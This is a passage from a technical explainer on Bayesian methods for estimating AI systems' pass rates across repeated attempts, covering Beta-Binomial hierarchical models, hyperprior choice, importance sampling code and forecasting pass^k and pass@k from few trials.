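variance = (1/M²) × Σ m_t(1 − m_t)/(n + 3), where m_t = (1 + k_t)/(n + 2)

Σ means the sum over all questions. Both formulas are exact and need no simulation. For the ten-task example, they give 0.642 and 0.032, the values in the no-pooling row. When answers can fall into more than two categories, such as wrong, partly right and right, the method uses the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to several categories. The evaluator chooses how many points each category is worth.

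Hariri and co-authors first tested the method on 11 artificial models, each with a known pass rate on each of 30 questions. They simulated up to 80 attempts per question and compared each method's ranking with the true one. As the number of attempts grew, their method's ranking approached the true one much faster than pass@k's did. Models with similar pass rates were still hard to rank. Two of the artificial models had average pass rates of 60.8% and 62.1%, and after 80 attempts per question the method put them in the right order 83.7% of the time. Reaching about 95% took 199 attempts per question, or nearly 6,000 per model.

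They then ranked 20 real models on four mathematics competitions: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and the 2025 Brown University Math Olympiad (BrUMO). Each model made 80 attempts at every question, and they used the ranking from all 80 as the reference. For 11 of the models, the ranking reached its final order after an average of 44 attempts on HMMT and 27 on BrUMO. The best version of pass@k needed about 70 on HMMT and 49 on BrUMO. On AIME 2025 the order was still changing at 80 attempts, and with all 20 models it did not settle on any of the four competitions.

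The paper therefore recommends letting models share a rank when the uncertainty is too large to separate them. Under this rule, the 20 models occupied 11 distinct ranks on AIME 2025, 13 on AIME 2024 and 14 on each of the other two benchmarks. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 came first on all four benchmarks, with a clear lead over the second-placed model.

The faster convergence owes nothing to the Bayesian part of the method. For pass/fail results, the estimate can be rewritten as

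1/(n + 2) + n/(n + 2) × observed average

The paper proves that if every model makes the same number of attempts, the Bayesian estimate always increases with the observed average, so both give the same ranking. In the experiments, averages settle down sooner than pass@k, though the comparison on real models somewhat favors averages because the reference ranking is also based on them. A system that always passes half of the tasks and never passes the rest has an average of 50% and a pass@8 of 50%, while a system with a 40% chance on every task has an average of 40% and a pass@8 of 98%. More attempts will not make the rankings by average and by pass@8 agree, and an evaluator who gets eight tries at each task should prefer the second system.

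The method adds a measure of uncertainty to the plain average, but it covers only the questions asked. With 80 attempts at each of the 30 AIME questions, the 95% interval extends at most two percentage points either side of the estimate. Yet the model gpt-oss-20b-high ranked third on AIME 2025 and eleventh on BrUMO. The competitions differ in style, so this isn't a clean test of new tasks of the same kind, but it shows how much the choice of questions can matter even when the pass rate on those questions is known precisely.

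*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) also gives each prompt an independent Beta prior. It uses the resulting uncertainties to choose which prompt to sample next. This method needed fewer samples than spreading them evenly across prompts.

### What separate uniform priors cost

A uniform prior adds two pseudo-counts, one pass and one failure, which hardly matter in a single test of 100 attempts. But if each task has its own uniform prior, each task gets its own two pseudo-counts, so adding tasks doesn't reduce their weight relative to the real attempts.

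Suppose the true pass rate is 0.9 on every task and the system makes three attempts at each. It passes 2.7 of them on average, so the average estimate is

(2.7 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.74

Adding tasks makes this estimate more precise, but the estimate remains 16 points too low. A typical 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 0.85 with ten tasks, from 0.71 to 0.77 with 100, and from 0.73 to 0.75 with 1,000.

Independent uniform priors on each task's pass rate together imply a strong opinion about the average, even though each prior looks harmless by itself. Hardly anyone holds such a strong opinion about an AI system they haven't tested yet. With 30 tasks, the average pass rate has a prior standard deviation of only 0.053, so before the first attempt there is about a 95% probability that the average is between 0.40 and 0.60. With 100 tasks, the range narrows to 0.44 to 0.56.

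More attempts per task help because they reduce the weight of each prior. But even with 80 attempts at each of 30 tasks, the average estimate is 0.89 when the true rate is 0.9 on every task. That error of 0.01 is more than one and a half times the posterior standard deviation.

The ranking in *Don't Pass@k* avoids the problem because the priors pull every model towards 0.5 in the same proportion. This is no longer true when the models make different numbers of attempts. A model with an observed average of 90% from three attempts per task gets an estimate of 0.74, while one with 80% from 80 attempts per task gets 0.79 and ranks higher. The absolute scores are unreliable too, which matters to a buyer who needs a 90% pass rate. For pass/fail results, the paper gives a helpful conversion that uses the plain average as the estimate and multiplies the posterior standard deviation by (n + 2)/n.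 In the ten-task example, this gives an estimate of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.039.

### Partial pooling

The hierarchical model corrects the error at its source by estimating μ and κ from the results instead of fixing them at ½ and 2. For given values of μ and κ, the usual Beta update applies to each task. The posterior for θ_t is

Beta(κμ + k_t, κ(1 − μ) + n_t − k_t)

and its mean is

κ/(κ + n_t) × μ + n_t/(κ + n_t) × k_t/n_t

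Partial pooling estimates each task's pass rate as a weighted average of its own observed rate and the shared mean. The shared mean gets more weight when the tasks have similar pass rates or when the task has few attempts.

In the case with three attempts per task and a true rate of 0.9 everywhere, we can expect about 73 of 100 tasks to have three passes, 24 to have two, 3 to have one and almost none to have zero. A uniform distribution of task pass rates would produce about 25 of each. The results are therefore strong evidence against μ = ½ and κ = 2, but this evidence has no effect under separate priors, because each task's posterior depends only on its own three attempts. The hierarchical model uses the results from all the tasks, which lead to a μ near 0.9 and a large κ, so the estimates move towards 0.9 instead of 0.5. With μ = 0.9 and κ = 50, a task with one pass in three would get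 an estimate of 0.87, compared with 0.40 under its own uniform prior. The average of all the estimates stays close to 0.9, and its error shrinks as the evaluator adds tasks.

In the ten-task example the tasks differ so much that there is little to borrow. With μ = 0.67 and κ = 2/3, the shared mean has a weight of only 6%:

| Passes in ten | Observed rate | Separate uniform prior | Partial pooling |
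|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The partial-pooling estimates average 0.67, the same as the observed rates. Complete pooling would assign 0.67 to every task, which is far too high for a task with no passes in ten attempts. However, the partial-pooling model assumes that only the results distinguish one task from another. An evaluator who knew beforehand that three of the tasks were much harder should put them in a separate group or include difficulty in the model.

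*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to topics within large question-answering datasets. Some topics have few questions, so the observed accuracy on them is unreliable. The method combines a topic's observed accuracy with a prediction based on the model's accuracy on other topics, weighting the two separately for each topic. Across several datasets, its estimates had substantially lower squared errors than the observed accuracy alone. Its intervals were also narrower, and their coverage was close to the stated level.

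A hierarchical model gives one posterior for the average of the tested θ_t and another for μ, and analysts can easily report the wrong one. The software in *Knowing When to Stop* reports the average over the tested tasks. In a simulation with κ = 10, ten attempts per task and 20 to 100 tasks, the software's 94% intervals contained the true μ only about 80% of the time. The paper attributes the shortfall to finite samples and to the indirect way the model estimates a population mean.

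A mismatch between the two targets would explain nearly all of it. With κ = 10 and ten attempts per task, the standard deviation for μ is √2 times the one for the tested tasks. A 94% interval that is too narrow by that factor should contain μ about 82% of the time. The interval widths also fit this explanation. For true averages from 0.1 to 0.9, the average width should be about 0.071 for the tested tasks and about 0.100 for μ. The simulation's average was 0.070. If this explanation is right, the model was working properly, and an evaluator who wants to predict performance on new tasks only needs to use the posterior for μ.

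## How is the concentration estimated, and is the model still conjugate?

The ten-task example used a fixed κ of 2/3. In practice an evaluator has to estimate κ and μ from the same results as the task pass rates, and a Bayesian evaluator needs a prior for each. Bowyer and colleagues use this model:

μ ~ Beta(1, 1)

κ ~ Gamma(1, 1)

θ_t ~ Beta(κμ, κ(1 − μ))

each attempt at task t ~ Bernoulli(θ_t)

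The last line means that each attempt at task t passes with probability θ_t. The top two lines are hyperpriors, which are priors on the parameters of another prior. The density of Gamma(c, d) is proportional to

κ^(c − 1) × e^(−dκ)

and its mean is c/d. For Gamma(1, 1) the density is simply e^(−κ), with a mean of 1. (Some software expects 1/d in place of d, and confusing the two changes the prior unless d is 1.)

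This model is conjugate for the task pass rates but not for μ or κ. Given μ and κ, each pass rate has a closed-form Beta posterior, so only μ and κ need to be estimated numerically.

### The conjugate part

For known μ and κ, each task has the Beta posterior from the previous section, with parameters κμ + k_t and κ(1 − μ) + n_t − k_t. Averaging over the possible values of θ_t leaves a Beta-Binomial probability for the number of passes on that task. The likelihood of μ and κ is the product of these probabilities over all tasks:

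L(μ, κ) = Π C(n_t, k_t) × B(κμ + k_t, κ(1 − μ) + n_t − k_t) / B(κμ, κ(1 − μ))

With 100 tasks, the model has 102 unknowns, and this step removes the 100 pass rates exactly, leaving only μ and κ. The posterior for any task's pass rate is an average of Beta distributions, weighted by the posterior probability of each pair of μ and κ, and this average is not itself a Beta distribution.

### Why the Gamma prior is not conjugate here

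The Gamma distribution is a conjugate prior in a different model. Suppose a deployed system makes errors at an average rate of λ per day, and the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. The likelihood of x errors in m days is proportional to λ^x × e^(−mλ). Multiplying this by a Gamma(c, d) prior gives

λ^(c + x − 1) × e^(−(d + m)λ)

which is Gamma(c + x, d + m). With a Gamma(1, 1) prior, 6 errors in 4 days give Gamma(7, 5), with a mean of 1.4 errors per day. This works because λ appears in the likelihood only as a power and inside an exponential.

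κ appears in a less convenient way. With two attempts at a task, the possible results have these probabilities:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Two passes | μ(κμ + 1)/(κ + 1) |
| One pass | 2μ(1 − μ)κ/(κ + 1) |
| No passes | (1 − μ)(κ(1 − μ) + 1)/(κ + 1) |

If the system passes once in two attempts, the posterior for κ at a given μ is proportional to e^(−κ) × κ/(κ + 1). This would be Gamma(2, 1) without the κ + 1 in the denominator, but with that term it doesn't match Gamma(c, d) for any c and d.

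For k passes in n attempts, the part of the likelihood that involves κ is

Γ(κμ + k)/Γ(κμ) × Γ(κ(1 − μ) + n − k)/Γ(κ(1 − μ)) × Γ(κ)/Γ(κ + n)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole: Γ(m) = (m − 1)! when m is a positive whole number. The Gamma prior on the concentration isn't conjugate to the likelihood, even though the Gamma distribution is named after this function. μ also appears inside the gamma functions, so in general its Beta prior isn't conjugate either.

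### Restoring conjugacy with extra variables

There is a well-known trick for a similar problem. Escobar and West (1995), in *Bayesian Density Estimation and Inference Using Mixtures*, worked with Dirichlet processes, which can sort observations into an unknown number of groups. These also have a concentration parameter, and a Gamma prior is a common choice for it. If n observations fall into g groups, the likelihood of κ is proportional to κ^g × Γ(κ)/Γ(κ + n). The awkward ratio can be written as an integral:

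Γ(κ)/Γ(κ + n) = 1/Γ(n) × ∫ x^(κ − 1) × (1 − x)^(n − 1) dx, for x from 0 to 1

We treat x as another unknown. For a given x, κ appears only in κ^g and x^κ. Since x^κ equals e^(κ ln x), the posterior for κ is again a Gamma distribution. For a given κ, x follows a Beta(κ, n) distribution. A program can therefore alternate between drawing x and drawing κ. Escobar and West use the same method but draw x from Beta(κ + 1, n), which makes the distribution of κ given x a mixture of two Gamma distributions.

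Only part of this carries over to the Beta-Binomial model. Each task contributes a ratio Γ(κ)/Γ(κ + n_t), which an extra variable x_t can handle. But the other two ratios are products such as

Γ(κμ + k)/Γ(κμ) = κμ × (κμ + 1) × … × (κμ + k − 1)

and the Dirichlet process problem has only a simple power in their place.

These products need their own extra variables. For each factor κμ + i, the program replaces the sum by κμ with probability κμ/(κμ + i), and by i otherwise. It does the same for the factors from the failures, with κ(1 − μ) in place of κμ. If it keeps κμ in S factors and κ(1 − μ) in F factors, the updates are

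κ ~ Gamma(1 + S + F, 1 − Σ ln x_t)

μ ~ Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

Both hyperpriors become conjugate once the extra variables are given. The evaluator still has to simulate, because the extra variables are unknown and the posterior has no closed formula without them. Only two of the unknowns are difficult, so simpler methods are available.

### Importance sampling

Bowyer and colleagues compute the posterior by importance sampling. They draw 10,000 pairs of μ and κ from the hyperpriors, without looking at the results. Each pair gets a weight equal to L(μ, κ), the probability of the actual results under that pair. They then draw 10,000 times from the pairs, with replacement and in proportion to the weights, and take the middle 95% of the resulting values of μ. Applied to the ten-task example, the method looks like this:

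```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import betabinom

passes = np.array([10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 3, 1, 0])
K = 10_000
rng = np.random.default_rng()

mu = rng.beta(1, 1, size=(K, 1))
kappa = rng.gamma(1, 1, size=(K, 1))
logw = betabinom.logpmf(passes, 10, kappa * mu, kappa * (1 - mu)).sum(axis=1)
w = np.exp(logw - logw.max())
w /= w.sum()

keep = rng.choice(K, size=K, p=w)
np.percentile(mu[keep], [2.5, 97.5])     # about 0.41 to 0.81
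np.percentile(kappa[keep], [2.5, 97.5])  # about 0.3 to 2.1
1 / np.sum(w**2)                         # effective number of draws: about 2,000
```

The posterior mean of μ is about 0.63, below the observed rate of 0.67. This is partly because the 100 attempts carry only as much information as about 16 independent ones, so the uniform prior on μ has more influence. The interval for μ is about as wide as the earlier one that treated the tasks as a sample, but it cannot go above 1. The posterior median of κ is about 0.9, with a wide interval because ten tasks provide little information about how much tasks of this kind differ.

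The last line of the code checks the method by computing the effective number of draws, which would be 10,000 if all the weights were equal. Here it is about 2,000, because many pairs fit the results poorly and get almost no weight. With ten times as many tasks, the plausible range narrows by a factor of about √10 for both μ and κ, so only about a tenth as many prior draws land in it. With 100 similarly varied tasks, about 200 effective draws would remain, and with 1,000 tasks only about 20, which is far too few to estimate a 95% interval. An evaluator could draw more pairs, or draw them from a distribution closer to the posterior and multiply each weight by the ratio of the prior density to that distribution's density.

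For small evaluations, speed isn't a concern. The slowest of Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian calculations took about a fifth of a second.

### What Gamma(1, 1) assumes

A Gamma(1, 1) prior on κ strongly favors large differences between tasks. It gives κ an 86% probability of being below 2. When μ is 0.5, such values make both parameters of the Beta distribution less than 1, so task pass rates cluster near 0 and 1. The prior gives κ only about a 0.01% probability of exceeding 9. Even at κ = 9, task pass rates with a mean of 0.5 have a standard deviation of 0.16, so this prior nearly rules out sets of similar tasks.

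That expectation suits a system that passes most tasks every time and fails the rest every time, as GPT-6 Astra did on the computer-use benchmark in the previous section. It is much less suitable for tasks of similar difficulty.

One alternative is to put a prior on the correlation ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does this with a Beta(2, 2) prior in a Beta-Binomial model of repeated judgments by language models. Since ρ = 1/(κ + 1), this implies a prior on the concentration κ.

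Chapter 5 of *Bayesian Data Analysis*, the textbook by Andrew Gelman and co-authors, uses a flat prior on 1/√κ, which is proportional to the spread of the pass rates when κ is large. This gives κ a prior density proportional to κ^(−3/2). The area under this density is infinite, so the posterior is a proper distribution only if at least one task has both a pass and a failure. Bob Carpenter's tutorial on repeated binary trials, written for the statistical software Stan, uses a density proportional to κ^(−5/2) for κ above 1 and excludes smaller values.

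To see how much the choice matters, compare the ten-task example with ten tasks on which a system gets

10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 6 and 6

passes in ten attempts. These counts vary about as much as they would if every task had a pass rate of 80%. Approximate numerical integration gives these results:

| Hyperprior | Prior probability that κ < 2 | Prior probability that κ > 9 | Posterior median of κ, varied tasks | Posterior median of κ, similar tasks |
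|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 1) | 86% | 0.01% | 0.9 | 3 |
| Beta(2, 2) on ρ | 74% | 2.8% | 0.9 | 7 |
| Carpenter | 65% | 3.7% | 1.2 | 7 |
| Gelman and co-authors | undefined | undefined | 0.7 | 30 |

For the varied tasks, three of the four priors give similar estimates of the concentration. Carpenter's prior gives a higher estimate because it excludes the values below 1 that fit these results best. His tutorial applies the prior to baseball batting records, where success rates vary much less between players than an AI system's pass rates often vary between tasks.

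For the similar tasks, the estimated concentration depends mostly on the prior, which also affects the estimate of μ. With a Gamma(1, 1) prior, the estimate of μ is about 0.74, although the system passed 80 of its 100 attempts, and the interval is about 1.7 times as wide as under complete pooling. The interval is at least too wide rather than too narrow, but the evaluator loses much of the benefit of having similar tasks.

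Importance sampling also works poorly in this case. With 100 tasks in the same proportions, the posterior for κ would peak between 10 and 11, but 10,000 draws from Gamma(1, 1) will more often than not include no value above 10. The few highest draws would get nearly all the weight.

The Beta(2, 2) prior on ρ seems a better default for an evaluator who doesn't know how much the tasks differ. It gives nearly the same answer as Gamma(1, 1) for the varied tasks, and puts more prior probability on tasks being similar. Running the analysis with two different hyperpriors is also useful, since a large change in the answer means the results provide little information about κ.

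### Grids, Markov chains and fitted priors

A grid is the simplest reliable way to compute the posterior. The program evaluates the prior times L(μ, κ) at every combination of, say, 200 values of μ and 200 of κ, then divides by the total. These 40,000 evaluations are easy for a computer, and the method adds no random error. The values of κ should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and extend far enough that the posterior is negligible at both ends. Grids become impractical with many more unknowns, such as a separate μ and κ for each of ten groups of tasks.

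Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can handle many unknowns. It generates a sequence of values, each depending on the one before, that visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability. Unlike with importance sampling from the prior, most of the samples fall where the posterior is high. A chain can get stuck, so analysts run several and check that they agree.

The measurement-error paper did this in Stan, with four chains of 2,000 iterations each. Of its 182 fits, 181 met the convergence criteria, 14 of them only after a longer run. The paper excluded the remaining fit because its chains differed too much.

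Empirical Bayes finds the values of μ and κ that make the results most probable, then treats them as known. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits a Beta prior to each language model's results on 57 mathematics problems. With that prior fixed, every problem has a Beta posterior, so the analysis is conjugate again. However, the posteriors leave out the uncertainty about μ and κ, which can be large when there are only a few dozen tasks.

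Tironi, Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, account for some of that uncertainty. They fit the prior by maximum likelihood and use the curvature of the likelihood at its peak to estimate how uncertain the prior's parameters are. They also allow mixtures of up to four Beta distributions, in case one cannot describe the tasks. On repeated attempts at mathematics and science questions, their selection rule chose a single Beta distribution in 95% of fits. This supports the simple model, although the rule penalises extra components and small benchmarks provide little evidence for them.

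The fitted prior helps most when the evaluator wants to predict longer runs than they have observed. Tironi and colleagues used ten attempts per task to estimate the probability that a model passes all of 60 attempts. With the fitted prior, the average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12.0 when they treated each task's observed pass rate as the true rate. When a task has at least as many observed attempts as the run being predicted, they recommend a direct estimate that needs no prior.

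Their intervals rely on having many tasks and on the likelihood peaking at finite, positive parameter values. The similar tasks in the table break the second condition because the likelihood keeps rising as κ grows, so the best fit is an infinite κ, meaning that all tasks have the same pass rate. The software will stop at the upper limit the programmer set, and the curvature there is not a valid measure of uncertainty. A hyperprior avoids this problem by making very large values of κ less probable.

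### When the results say nothing about κ

As the previous section explained, results with one attempt per task carry no information about κ. Statisticians call such a parameter unidentifiable.

The software will still print an estimate. With a Gamma(1, 1) prior, the posterior for κ is also Gamma(1, 1), with a median of 0.69 and a 95% interval from 0.03 to 3.7. An evaluator could easily mistake these figures for something learned from the data, but they come entirely from the prior.

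The posterior for μ is the same Beta distribution as in the simple model, but estimates for individual tasks depend heavily on κ. After one attempt, partial pooling gives the shared mean a weight of κ/(κ + 1), which averages about 40% under Gamma(1, 1), though the results provide no evidence for that figure over 5% or 95%.

Two attempts per task provide some information about κ, because κ affects how often the system passes one attempt and fails the other. If μ is 0.5, this happens on 25% of tasks when κ is 1 and on 45% when κ is 9. With ten tasks, the expected counts are 2.5 and 4.5, which are too close to tell the two values of κ apart. With 100 tasks, they are 25 and 45, and the difference is clear.

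### Does the interval contain the true average?

Bowyer and colleagues tested the model on simulated, grouped results. Their example of a group is several questions about the same passage of text, but the mathematics is the same for several attempts at one task. They drew μ and κ from the hyperpriors, drew a pass rate for each group, simulated the results, and checked how often various 95% intervals contained μ.

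The main competitor was the normal approximation with a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within groups. For N attempts with an overall pass rate of p, it is

√( Σ (k_t − n_t p)² ) / N

In the ten-task example this equals 0.117, which gives an interval from 0.44 to 0.90. The formula needs no model of how the tasks differ but, like the ordinary normal approximation, it gives an interval of zero width when the system passes every attempt.

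Only the hierarchical Bayesian model had the right coverage across the sample sizes. Methods that ignored the groups did badly, including the Wilson and simple Beta intervals that work well for independent tests. The clustered standard error also failed in small samples, even though it was designed for grouped data.

The simulation is good evidence against ignoring the groups. It is weaker evidence for the Bayesian model, because it drew μ and κ from the same hyperpriors that the analysis assumed. This almost guaranteed correct average coverage, as with the simple Beta interval.

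Bowyer and colleagues removed half of this advantage in further tests. As with the simple model, they drew μ from three non-uniform distributions, and also fixed it at three values, while the analysis still assumed a uniform prior. Coverage stayed close to the stated level. But in every test they report, κ came from Gamma(1, 1), so similar tasks hardly ever appeared in the simulations. The example with 80 passes in 100 suggests that the intervals would be wider than necessary for such tasks. Repeating the experiment with κ fixed at 0.2, 2, 20 and 200 would show whether they are.

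### Bounds over a set of priors

Instead of choosing one hyperprior, an evaluator can try a whole set and report the range of answers. HIP-LLM, the method in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, does this. The paper introduces the idea with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. If the prior can be any Beta(a, b) with a and b between 1 and 3, the posterior mean is (3 + a)/(10 + a + b), which can be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper gives a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which is a mistake.)

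In HIP-LLM, a group is an area of use, such as basic Python programming. Areas in the same domain share a μ and a κ, with these hyperpriors:

μ ~ Beta(a, b), with a and b each between 1 and 12

κ ~ Gamma(c, d), with c and d each between 1 and 25

The prior mean of κ is c/d, so it ranges from 0.04, which means almost no pooling, to 25. For each domain, the program computes the posterior under 160 combinations of a, b, c and d, using a grid of 2,000 points. It then plots the lowest and highest cumulative probability at every pass rate. The gap between the two curves shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior.

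The ranges can also express an expert's opinion. In the paper's example, an expert expects a pass rate between 0.8 and 0.9, so a ranges from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. But if a and b vary separately, the set also includes Beta(8, 4), whose mean is 0.67. A few implausible priors like this one can determine the reported bounds, so the extreme combinations are worth checking.

The paper applies HIP-LLM to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two coding and two reading benchmarks. Changing a and b mainly moved the overall estimate, while changing c and d mainly affected the width of the bounds. Sonnet 4.5 ranked first overall, just ahead of GPT-4o, and all four models had an expected pass rate of about 0.80 to 0.87 on the next task.

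These results don't agree with the paper's own data. GPT-4o passed only 55% of the questions on one reading benchmark, where the other models passed 82% to 86%. Under the paper's weights for the four benchmarks, GPT-4o's overall observed pass rate is about 68%, the lowest of the four models.

A simulation with a known overall pass rate of 0.586 is more informative. It used four areas with between 100 and 1,000 tests each:

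| Method | Posterior median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate uniform priors | 0.578 | 0.549 to 0.606 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.574 to 0.582 | 0.545 to 0.610 |

Trying the whole set of priors moved the median by less than one percentage point and made the interval about 14% wider. These effects are small because of the number of tests. Even if κ is 25, the shared mean has a weight of only 20% in an area with 100 tests, and 2% in one with 1,000. With 20 tests per area, the weight would be 56%, and the bounds would probably be much further apart. The paper calls this its small-sample setting, but the samples are large compared with those in many evaluations where a prior is needed.

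The paper also reports results for a version with ten times as many tests. Two rows of those results must contain an error, because HIP-LLM's medians lie below its 90% interval, and the interval has to contain the median under every prior in the set. The paper gives only one set of results for each sample size, so it doesn't show how often the bounds contain the true rate.

These bounds are all for areas the evaluator has tested. A bound on the pass rate in a new area would depend directly on κ, and each domain has only two areas from which to estimate it, so the choice of hyperprior would matter far more.

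## What do these models show on real AI evaluations?

On nearly every task in the computer-use benchmark described earlier, GPT-6 Astra either passed all five attempts or failed all five. Such all-or-nothing results are common in evaluations of AI agents.

### More variation than the binomial allows

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, reports this pattern on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for agents. The institute tested four language models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, with about ten attempts per task in each setup. On most tasks, a model passed every attempt or failed every one.

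They then fitted two statistical models to the 11,650 results. Both predict a pass rate from the language model, difficulty level, reasoning effort and task. The binomial model treats this prediction as the actual pass rate, while the Beta-Binomial model draws the actual rate from a Beta distribution centred on the prediction, with concentration κ. The Beta-Binomial model did better on WAIC, a score that estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data, and the team recommends it for agent evaluations. The prior on κ did not force this result. The team used Gamma(1, 0.1), which has a mean of 10 and gives κ only an 18% chance of being below 2, compared with 86% under the Gamma(1, 1) prior of Bowyer and colleagues.

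This κ has a narrower meaning than the κ in earlier sections. Both versions already include an effect for each task, shared by all the language models, so κ measures the variation that remains, such as when one language model always solves a task and another never does. It may also absorb some ordinary differences in difficulty, because the prior on the task effects favours small values. WAIC compares how well the two versions predict and doesn't measure the size of the extra variation.

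*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper by Buran and Čadek, separates difficulty from the remaining variation more explicitly. It starts with a Rasch model from educational testing, which gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty. The log-odds of a pass are the ability minus the difficulty. The paper then adds a single parameter, κ, for the variation around this prediction. If an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, the Rasch model gives it a 50% pass rate on that task. With κ added, the pass rate is instead drawn from Beta(κ/2, κ/2), so it is usually near 0 or 1 when κ is small.

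Adding κ markedly improved the fit on both AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The agents' ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, because κ mainly affects the spread of the results and not their average. The standard methods, which leave out κ, substantially understated the uncertainty, so a leaderboard based on them can have the right order but make the gaps between agents look far more certain than they are.

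Unlike the two earlier results, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a typical value for the broader κ, the one that includes differences in difficulty. Wang grouped language models of similar accuracy and calculated each group's share of correct answers on each question. On MATH500 (mathematics problems) and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), these shares closely followed Beta(p, 1 − p), where p is the average accuracy. The two parameters add up to 1, so κ is 1 and the correlation between two attempts at the same question is one half.

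A κ of 1 is also the mean of the Gamma(1, 1) prior, which makes that prior look less arbitrary. But Wang also found that κ tends to fall as accuracy rises, so better language models have more questions that they nearly always pass or nearly always fail. If a model instead guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice test, every question has a pass rate of 25% and κ is infinite. Combining results from several language models probably makes κ look larger than it is for any one of them, since a question that one model always passes and another always fails has a combined pass rate of 50%. GPT-6 Astra's computer-use results give a κ of only about 0.08.

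Ignoring correlations among repeated trials can make intervals several times too narrow. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) had four language models play strategic games, with 20 repetitions of each combination of game, opponent and type of information. The researchers computed Wilson intervals for each model's overall accuracy, then used a clustered bootstrap that resamples whole combinations instead of single trials. The clustered intervals were a median of 4.1 times wider across the four models.

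Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 17, so roughly 3,100 scored trials per model gave as much information as fewer than 200 independent ones. With 20 repetitions per combination, that design effect corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83 and a κ of about 0.2. When Zhang and Sarkar pooled all four models, the ratio rose to 7.6. The figures are high partly because the combinations differed so much by design. One game had accuracies above 80% when the models had to infer the opponent's strategy from past moves, and another had accuracies below 3%. An evaluation with more uniform tasks would have a smaller ratio.

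### From a fitted curve to pass^k and pass@k

A low κ affects the results of repeated attempts as well as the error bars. Two systems with the same average pass rate can differ greatly in how often they succeed several times in a row, or at least once in several tries. The probability that all k attempts at a randomly chosen task pass is called pass^k, and the probability that at least one passes is called pass@k. After fitting a Beta distribution to the task pass rates, an evaluator can use it to calculate both for any k.

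Let the task pass rates follow Beta(a, b), with a = κμ and b = κ(1 − μ). On a task with pass rate θ, all k independent attempts pass with probability θ^k. Averaging this over the tasks gives

pass^k = ∫ θ^k × θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1) / B(a, b) dθ = B(a + k, b) / B(a, b)

The powers of θ combine just as they do when a Beta prior is updated. The ratio is also a simple product:

pass^k = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

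The first factor is the average pass rate. Each later factor is the chance that the next attempt passes when all the earlier ones did. For pass@k, start with the probability that every attempt fails, (1 − θ)^k. The same integral with a and b exchanged then gives

pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

As an example, take Beta(0.4, 0.2), which has a mean of 0.67 and a κ of 0.6, close to the values in the ten-task example. The table compares it with a set of tasks that all have a pass rate of exactly two thirds:

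| k | pass^k, Beta(0.4, 0.2) | pass^k, identical tasks | pass@k, Beta(0.4, 0.2) | pass@k, identical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.99998 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With the varied tasks, the system passes a random task ten times in a row 42% of the time, because many tasks have pass rates close to 1. If the tasks were identical, it would do so only 2% of the time. However, ten attempts produce at least one success on only 87% of the varied tasks, compared with practically all of the identical ones. Calculating pass@10 from the average pass rate alone therefore greatly overestimates it.

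Tironi and colleagues show that when k is large, pass^k shrinks in proportion to k^(−b), and the share of tasks still unsolved shrinks in proportion to k^(−a). In this example, each doubling of k then lowers pass^k by about 13% and the unsolved share by about 24%. The parameter b describes how many tasks have pass rates near 1, which determines how reliable the system is over long runs. The parameter a describes how many have pass rates near 0, which determines how much retrying helps.

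### Forecasting sixty attempts from five

Suppose an evaluator has five attempts per task and wants to estimate pass^60. The obvious method is to raise each task's observed pass rate to the power of 60 and average the results. This method treats a task that passed all five attempts as certain to pass all 60, and a task that passed four as practically certain to fail at least once, since 0.8^60 is about one in a million. But if the task pass rates follow Beta(0.4, 0.2), a task that passed all five has the posterior Beta(5.4, 0.2) and only about a 60% chance of passing the next 60.

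The obvious method therefore reports the share of tasks where all five attempts passed, which estimates pass^5 instead of pass^60. In this example, it would give 0.49 on average, when the true value is 0.30. For pass@60, it counts every task with no passes as unsolvable, so it would give about 0.83 instead of 0.94. With ten attempts per task, the errors would still be about 13 points for pass^60 and 7 points for pass@60.

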